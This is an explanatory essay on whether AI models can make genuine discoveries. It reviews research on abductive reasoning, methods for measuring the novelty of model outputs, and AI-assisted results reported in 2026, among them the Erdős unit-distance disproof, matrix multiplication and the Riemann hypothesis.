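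Some of the disagreement is about what "abduction" means. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. His claim is about causes that nobody has yet described. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were generally less accurate at abduction than at deduction, which does not mean they cannot do it. Zahavy's own example of an abductive leap without the physical element is the ARC series of reasoning tests, and the best models now do well even on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

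### Does a jump need a body?

One reply is that Einstein's route wasn't the only one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an argument by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations without the falling observer. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, and treated gravity as the effect of a particle called the graviton. His derivation shows that the theory doesn't logically depend on an imagined fall. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911, and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, so his route doesn't show that anyone could have found the theory that way first.

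Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, looks for a counterexample among AI systems. He describes a model that received a diagram from research on the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the diagram was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer calls this kind of inference "identity abduction". It counts only if the match is absent from the prompt, the model states exactly what corresponds to what, and the match has a consequence that we can check afterwards.

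Farmer rightly says that one real case refutes a universal "cannot", and he claims nothing more for it. But both structures already existed, so in Boden's terms the model combined familiar ideas. Even if one accepts the case, it refutes only the claim that all scientific abduction needs a body, and leaves open whether a model could formulate a new principle. The equivalence principle is similar, though, in that it also equates two things that people had treated as separate.

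*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests one part of a jump, giving up the natural answer when it can't be right. In the simplest problem, a hidden set contains one known element. An operation rearranges the set but leaves that element alone, and doing it twice puts everything back. The natural answer is a set with just the known element. The problem then requires that the operation move something and that the set have at most three elements. The only solution is to invent two more elements that swap places.

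GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra requirements, and found the correct alternative in 159 of 162 attempts with them. These models can clearly move past their first idea. But they were told that it was wrong and what the replacement had to satisfy, while Einstein had to work out both himself. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the task of generating the constraints to future tests.

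### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models can't jump, but they reject his explanation that every jump needs a body. Their example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, and in 1900 Planck solved this problem by proposing that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate units of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. His solution came from mathematics and involved no imagined bodily experience, which makes it a good counterexample.

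Their own explanation is that a system must pay for its errors. They propose that it can generate a new axiom only if some internal cost rises with the size of its error:

∂(cost) / ∂(error) > 0

A language model with fixed weights uses the same energy to produce a wrong token as a right one, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad theory.

The history doesn't fit Balani and Panda's account very well. Planck already had a formula that matched the measured spectrum and was looking for a way to derive it, so data played a larger part than they suggest. Their other example is Ludwig Boltzmann, who suffered personally and professionally for insisting that atoms were real. But he was right, so he didn't suffer because of an error. Years of frustration and a damaged career are also very different from the energy a computation uses.

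The mathematical argument also has a gap. Balani and Panda prove that a model's weights, its sampling temperature and the context determine how uncertain it is about the next token. They infer that this uncertainty can't depend on whether a question is familiar. That doesn't follow, because the weights and the context also determine how familiar the question is. They do cite an experiment in which a Llama model's accuracy dropped from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unusual ones while its uncertainty hardly changed. This is evidence that the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it is likely to be wrong, which is a weakness for scientific work, but it doesn't show that the model could never propose the right idea. Balani and Panda have suggested, but not run, an experiment that would build hardware on which errors use up energy and check whether its hypotheses are better.

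## How can one tell whether an output is new?

A cutoff date limits what a vintage model could have been trained on. Ordinary models are trained on so much text that someone has to compare their output with what already existed, and every way of doing this can wrongly classify something old as new.

### Matching words

Suppose a textbook contains the first of these sentences, and a model explaining velite writes the second.

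> Heat swells the grains and presses them together.

> As the granules warm, they expand and squeeze against one another.

The simplest measure of an output's novelty is the share of its n-grams, or sequences of n words, that never occur in the training data. This measure can mistake a paraphrase for new content. A sentence that rewords a textbook passage without repeating any two-word sequence from the book would count as completely new compared with that book, when n is two or more.

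The choice of n also matters. People have already written nearly every two-word sequence in a typical physics paper but almost none of its twenty-word sequences, whether or not the paper contains a new idea.

### Matching meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead. They used an embedding model, a network that turns passages into vectors and gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An output's novelty is its distance from the closest passage in the training data:

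novelty = smallest value of 1 − cos(output, passage)

In practice they worked in three steps:

1. Retrieve the 100 training passages most similar to the output.
2. Cut the output into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, and score each chunk's best match among those passages with a finer, token-by-token comparison.
3. Divide the scores by the median score of comparable reference text, usually written by people.

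Some kinds of text, such as solutions to maths problems, all look rather alike, and the last step adjusts for this. A final score of 1 means the output resembles the training data about as much as the reference text does. A higher score means the output is less new.

The tests used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data is public. When continuing a human text, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no text to continue. Among answers marked correct, solutions to school maths problems were closer to the training data than answers to general questions. Versions trained to follow instructions generally scored as more novel than the base versions.

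One example shows how such a score can mislead. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 answered that it isn't harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained version answered that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51, which makes it much more novel. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the second is more misleading, because blockages are rare and the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system.

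Embeddings can also miss a real difference. Changing "rises" to "falls" in a sentence about a metal's resistance reverses the claim, but would probably change the sentence's embedding very little. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, compared pairs of computer science papers, one new and one older, and found that the new one was farther from earlier papers only 61% to 62% of the time. For patent applications the figure was 51% to 52%, which is close to chance. Many of these papers and applications surely contained little that was new, but the result suggests that new work needn't have an unusual embedding.

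Both kinds of comparison need access to the training data, which rules out most commercial models.

### Searching for prior work

An expert can recognise an old method under a new name. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals newly written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had showcased.

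The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit, and 5 meant that the method matched one or two papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes another six documents with such scores, for which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier papers' authors.

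One showcased proposal described a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is. Its method matched a 2023 paper's step by step, except that the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected) was called a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because they were rating the proposal's novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

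The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too quick to find it. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the score by 2 points or more. The experts didn't search for sources for any human-written proposals, so the study can't show whether AI does worse than people. A match also can't show whether the model copied the idea or rediscovered it.

Automated searches did much worse. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals, then measured how many of the disguised proposals two models could detect.

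| Model | Given the source paper | From memory | With a literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 1.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

The models could usually detect the resemblance once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well search better. But even a thorough search can miss a source, especially an unpublished one. For example, the website that listed Erdős problem 397 as open had missed a version of it from 2012.

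### Facts seen only once

We can estimate how much remains unseen without checking outputs one at a time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 observations are of facts that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of an unseen fact is 30/1,000, or 3%. This makes sense because, if we remove one of the 1,000 observations at random, there is a 3% chance that its fact would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

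*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* applies this estimate to discovery. It builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala about calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often statements occur. They showed that the share of such a model's statements that are false must be at least roughly the share of facts in its training data that appear only once. Under their theory, discovery is almost impossible, because all unseen statements are treated as equally likely to be true, and nearly all of them are false.

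The newer paper adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible. Each has a probability between α and β of being true. The theorem then limits the probability that the model produces a true statement from the frontier:

discovery ≤ β × (μ + calibration error + sampling error)

discovery ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − calibration error − sampling error − a small term)

Here μ is the share of observations whose fact was seen only once, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ is 3%, α is 0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.5, then, ignoring the error terms, the chance of a discovery is between 0.3% and 1.5%. The model would also make between one and four false frontier statements for every discovery.

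The error terms matter a lot in small samples. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the sampling error is about 11 percentage points in the upper limit and 17 in the lower one, much larger than the 3%. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower limit rises above zero only with more than about 32,000 observations.

The theorem also assumes that every training document contains exactly one statement, that all these statements are true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It further assumes that if we group statements by the model's confidence in them, no group contains both frontier statements and statements from the training data. Ordinary web text breaks the first two assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. And because the theorem is about averages, we can't use it to determine whether a particular output is new.

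In the experiments, the researchers trained two open models on known materials and asked for the exact formulas of materials added to a database later. The models recovered more of these new formulas when the training data contained more sets of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that had just one example. A similar test on DNA sequences gave the same result. In a separate check on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both correct and false new answers became more common.

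More sets of elements seen only once usually means more variety, so the researchers repeated the materials test with 10,000 examples drawn from exactly 5,000 sets. The models still recovered more formulas as the share of examples from sets seen once rose from 0% to 40%. But at 0%, every set had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 sets had one example and the other 1,000 had six each, so some of the benefit could have come from the sets with six.

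The task was also narrower than "discovery" suggests, because the prompt named the elements. A model given iron and oxygen might only have to choose among a few formulas, such as FeO, Fe₂O₃ and Fe₃O₄.

### Asking a judge

Many developers of idea-generating systems use a cheaper method and have a language model rate the ideas' novelty. Aguilar Martín had models propose video games, research papers and patents, and had other models judge each proposal's novelty against the five most similar earlier items. He then rated some of the proposals without knowing how each had been produced. In four batches, the correlations between his ratings and the judges' were −0.32, 0.13, 0.34 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. He suspects that the judges give higher ratings to "specific, unfamiliar wording". The samples were small, he was the only human rater, and he didn't test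 his explanation directly.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such judgments are unstable. Six models judged which of two ideas was more novel. The ideas came from conference submissions whose reviewers had agreed about their originality. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs. It could also change accuracy by over 50 percentage points, and it made one judge more accurate and another less. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little.

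These judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may be better. *InsightPro* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ratings of 72 research ideas correlated at 0.59 with those of three experts, slightly above the experts' 0.57 with one another. This is encouraging, but the figures average over six qualities, only one of which is novelty, and the experts themselves agreed only moderately.

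Different measures of novelty can agree overall and still disagree about individual outputs. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), scores from a judge, embeddings and n-grams correlated at 0.66 to 0.80 across all responses, but at only 0.32 to 0.38 among responses to the same prompt. The measures mostly agreed on which prompts led to unusual responses, but agreed much less on which response to a given prompt was the most unusual.

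Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges preferred research questions written by models, while experts preferred questions taken from real papers. The scoring accounts for part of the judges' preference, because it compared the best of five model-written questions with a single question from a paper. If all six were equally good and the judge gave them random scores without ties, one of the model's questions would score highest five times out of six. But the scoring can't explain why the experts disagreed with the judges. The experts found many of the model-written questions too narrow.

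In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) compared judgments of novelty with later research. A model proposed ideas using literature from before June 2023, and Jiang looked for similar papers published over the next 30 months. Among 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature, those that a judge rated more novel tended to score lower on a measure that combined matches to later papers with those papers' success (correlation −0.29). One idea outside this group, a broad game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, got 8 out of 10 overall from the judge but matched no later paper.

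This is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because an idea that many researchers are about to have is likely to match a later paper, while a really original one may match nothing for decades. Some of the "future" papers may also have been in the model's training data, which ran until December 2023.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether ideas that sound good lead to good research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about them. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores from 1 to 10.

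| Quality | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and ended behind. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the differences between the final scores weren't significant when each idea counted once. So the study shows that the AI ideas' early advantage was unreliable, but not that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. The AI system is also more than two years old.

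The drop in novelty is the oddest result, because carrying out an idea can't change whether someone had thought of it before. Perhaps the later reviewers recognised earlier work more easily from a full paper, or perhaps disappointing results made the ideas seem less original. Either way, the first novelty ratings were not a stable measure of whether the ideas were new.

### New, correct and useful

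Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, had people rate 2,800 product ideas written by humans and language models. Ideas rated as more original tended to be rated as much less feasible (a correlation of −0.74), while originality was almost unrelated to utility (−0.08). Raters' views on whether an idea deserved investment depended far more on utility (0.71) than on originality (0.23). These ratings are first impressions from members of the public, but they show that a single "creativity" score could hide large differences in how original, feasible and useful an idea seems.

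An output can also be correct without being new, like the counterexample to Erdős problem 397. It can be new and correct but useless, like a model's sum of two random 40-digit numbers, which almost certainly nobody has written down before.

Novelty, correctness and usefulness need separate measurements. A literature search could reveal whether someone had already proposed that velite consists of loose grains, and squeezing the rod would test whether the suggestion was right. To find out whether the explanation was useful, someone would have to try using it, perhaps to design a better alloy.

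## What do the AI discoveries of 2026 show about invention?

Even a careful search can miss an earlier source for an ordinary research idea. But specialists have spent decades looking for solutions to famous open problems and would almost certainly know of a published one. AI models solved several such problems in 2026, so their solutions were very likely absent from the earlier literature.

Obscure problems are riskier evidence of invention because an earlier solution may have gone unnoticed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas Day 2025 what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model on its own. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem himself in 1977.

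It is harder to say how far the models departed from familiar ideas, and how much of the work people did.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With neighbouring points one unit apart, a row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid can give more pairs. A step of a across and b up has length √(a² + b²), so we choose a number N that is a sum of two squares in many ways, and shrink the grid until steps of length √N measure one unit. The table shows how this changes the number of pairs for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points.

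| Squared length of the step | As a sum of two squares | Steps of that length from one point | Pairs, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1² + 2² | 8 | 4.0 |
| 65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 | 7.9 |
| 1,105 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 | 15.3 |

The doubling comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Here the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 factor similarly. Multiplying by another prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

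In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries. For infinitely many values of n, this gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the old grids still give many more pairs at that size. But the conjecture was about growth as n increases without limit, and the number of pairs grows faster in the new arrangements.

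OpenAI's staff chose the problem only loosely, as part of a collection of Erdős problems on which they were testing the model. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then published a simplified version.

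### An exponent of 9/4

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

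| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schoolbook method | 1,000 billion |
| 2.37 | Best method before 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's result | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 0.1 billion |

In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4, followed in November by an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent (Andreas Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The October result required only one good algorithm, whereas the proof had to rule out every algorithm with a lower exponent, including those nobody has thought of. Outside researchers have re-proved the October result, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

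### An operator with no invariant subspace

An operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors, as a matrix does. Some operators leave part of the space closed off, so that vectors which start there stay there. Mathematicians call such a part an invariant subspace. For example, take infinite lists of numbers and the operator that moves every number one place to the right:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

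A list that begins with 0 turns into another list that begins with 0, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a standard setting for quantum mechanics, has one. (The whole space and the zero vector alone don't count, and the subspace must contain its own limits.)

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) describes a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that Anthropic posted on 2 December. The paper answers the problem by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

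The mathematician Per Enflo had built a counterexample decades earlier for a broader class of spaces. But *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (Enflo, 2023) argued that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, which the new counterexample shows is false.

People had posed both this problem and the matrix problem long before, so neither result shows a model finding its own question. It is less clear how closely people directed the models in these two cases than for the Erdős problem.

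### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million. The usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is

∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

For one million, this gives about 78,627, which is 129 too high. The hypothesis implies that, for every x above 2,657, the error is less than √x × ln x / (8π), which is about 550 for one million.

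On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. He chose the problem and guided much of the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he writes that he led the work to the right setting, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe".

His example builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. The argument limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated root at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold root at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to differentiate whole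 numbers in the same way. Alpöge and Claude's proof imitates the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X the chain should have length √X. A sum over the first million numbers would then need a thousand theta lifts.

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker. All of these checks passed. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, adds that the checks ruled out a known trick in such proofs, which is to change the definition of what is to be proved. A person still has to confirm that the final statements express the intended claims, but there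 are only five to read.

### Two kinds of surprise

The Erdős and matrix results contradicted what experts believed about mathematics. The Riemann proof contradicted what they believed about AI.

The Erdős result is the better evidence on whether models can leave familiar patterns. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, partly because they had proved that a similar statement holds for most other ways of measuring distance on a plane. A model that followed the prevailing view in its training data would have tried to prove the conjecture. Another example is the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 in July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

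Nearly everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it didn't require a model to reject a familiar belief. People were surprised that the proof came so soon. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was still out of AI's reach, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035.

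These successes are compatible with models' mistakes on puzzles, such as recommending switching doors in an altered Monty Hall problem. Somebody who asks about a puzzle usually gets a single unchecked answer, whereas in research a model can make many attempts and only a correct one has to survive checking. Familiar expectations also seem to hinder models in research. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude was at first sceptical of its own result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis.

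A list of announced successes is also weak evidence of how often models succeed. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in one project, or about 2.5%. The Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to the possible worry that AI companies choose famous problems that happen to suit their models. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had been naming it for decades as the result to watch for.

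### New ideas or new combinations?

Mathematicians who have studied these proofs mostly describe ideas that already existed, brought together in ways that nobody had tried or had made work.

The Erdős disproof uses number systems from algebraic number theory, and specialists already knew the tools that show these systems exist. They were surprised that the tools had anything to do with distances on a plane. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, expects AI to keep "revealing unexpected connections and pushing the existing technical machinery to its limit". Arul Shankar, another of the nine outside mathematicians, went further and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

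Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the experiment on planetary orbits, takes a position between these. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), Mullainathan calls the Erdős result real conceptual progress. In his view, the model introduced some small new abstractions and didn't rely on simple brute force. But it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and he doesn't put it on a level with Einstein's leap.

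A similar case in number theory is the proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, one of 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Specialists soon understood it, unlike the proof of the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

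A result from August suggests that AI discovery can involve more than recombination. While trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude made progress on a related question about the zeta function. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

It is too early to classify the proof of the full hypothesis. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. In March, Tao had predicted that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. He may turn out to be more accurate about the content of the proof than about its date. Alpöge describes some of the ideas as new. But in *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem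 is true". A computer can check a proof that nobody understands, but the check doesn't show which of the ideas are new.

Zador tried to measure the mixture of ideas directly by sorting the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. On his measure, the Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This fits a very broad combination of ideas, but Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned the files automatically from their names and the names of the results inside. The proof was also exceptionally long, and longer proofs can draw on more fields. Breadth alone doesn't show whether any of the connections were new.

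A result can be correct and new before anyone understands it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, which these AI proofs don't. That is a reasonable demand to make of mathematics as a human activity, but it doesn't show that nothing was invented. A shorter version may also eventually meet the demand. Within a week of the announcement, a team at Anthropic had rewritten the 17 million lines as 76,000.

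Invention, as defined at the start, doesn't require a new concept either. The result only has to go beyond routine application of a stated rule, and no such rule prescribed using algebraic number theory on a question about points on a plane. Bloom and three colleagues also used techniques related to the model's to disprove one version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. In Boden's terms, most of what people understand so far about the discoveries looks like combination and exploration, with no clear case of transformation comparable to Kekulé's ring. According to King, inventing concepts that a program's designers did not specify is an unresolved challenge that researchers have worked on since the 1970s.

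### Can supervised learning discover anything?

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make discoveries. Supervised learning trains a model on examples paired with the correct output, which for a language model is the next token of an existing text.

To see why this could be an obstacle, suppose that 99 out of 100 texts say a conjecture is true and the other says it is false. A model trained only to predict these texts does best by giving "true" a probability of 99%. It gets no reward for working out that the dissenting text is right. Zahavy's argument about abduction starts from a similar worry about learning by prediction.

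One reply is to add a checker. A model that is rarely right can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a program such as Lean can pick out a correct attempt. The checker tests whether a proof is correct, which imitation alone does not do. Price uses a looser version of this method, in which a fresh copy of the chatbot criticises each solution. However, this kind of search works only if the model is reasonably likely to produce the right idea.

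Sutton's critics can also point to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what works, whether or not anyone has written it before. In the string experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced shortcuts that were absent from pre-training. The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was a reasoning model, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning as well as on existing text. The discoveries of 2026 therefore don't refute Sutton's claim about supervised learning alone, but they make it less important because the strongest models no longer rely only on that method.

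The third reply is that imitation can produce invention. Some of the people who wrote the training data were inventive, so a good enough model of their writing should sometimes be inventive too. If one of 1,000 researchers starting on the same problem would have the crucial idea, a perfect imitator of the group would produce it about once in every 1,000 attempts, even if nothing in its training had rewarded discovery.

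This seems right in principle, and it shows that training a model to imitate doesn't necessarily make it unable to invent. But published papers mostly leave out the false starts and changes of direction that an imitator would need to learn. An imitator would also write about 999 failures for each success, so in practice this reply also depends on a person or program that can tell them apart.

To test Sutton's claim directly, researchers could give a model trained only on existing text many attempts at an open problem, and check its answers without showing it the results. If the model succeeded, the idea would have come from supervised learning, and the checking would only have identified it as correct.

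### Who did the inventing?

When a person and a model work together, it can be hard to tell which had the idea. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture is the clearest case of the idea coming from the model, because nobody steered it towards algebraic number theory. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the setting that made the later steps possible, and that choice was part of the invention. The proof also drew on at least one other AI result, since his timeline begins with a technique from OpenAI's release on 6 October.

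A model can still contribute more than its user. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers rest on ideas he "did not come up with". He digests, simplifies and generalises the model's output.

Institutions have not settled how to assign credit. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the Erdős paper, while Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces names Claude. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the institute drew up the rules "in a pre-AI era" and has not decided whether to pay. De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute over how much people contributed to OpenAI's September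 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

A biological finding from September raises a further doubt about whether someone else already had the idea. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

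There are at least three explanations for the match:

- The Copenhagen team's conversations got into Claude's training data. Anthropic denies this. According to The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, the company said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.
- People at Anthropic pointed the agents towards the right part of the data. Mestre, who did not allege deliberate copying, thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.
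- The agents found the system independently. Two groups that search similar databases for similar things can easily find the same one.

The finding looks the same under all three explanations, so measuring the output's novelty cannot distinguish between them. Records of the training data would help test the first, and the agents' full instructions, including any from earlier failed searches, would help test the second.

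Even if the agents worked independently, the finding is a less complete invention than the mathematical results. The agents noticed a system in existing data, but as of early October nobody knew what it did.

### Where there is no exact checker

According to King, mathematicians establish claims by proof, while empirical scientists establish them by physical experiment. A combination of known ideas can therefore be a finished result in mathematics, but in science it is often only a hypothesis. One of his examples is Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The connection was new, since no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, but it would take a clinical trial to show whether fish oil helped patients.

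This difference matters because much of the recent success in mathematics depends on producing many attempts and keeping the right one. Suppose a model writes 10,000 explanations for velite's falling resistance, and one is correct. If each takes a week to test in a single laboratory, testing them all takes 192 years. If the experiment also wrongly supports 5% of the false explanations, about 500 of them would pass along with the true one. Three further independent rounds of testing would probably remove them, but a flaw in the apparatus could make the same false explanations pass every time. A proof checker is much faster and much less likely to pass a false answer. Rubinstein took about a day to check the original Riemann proof.

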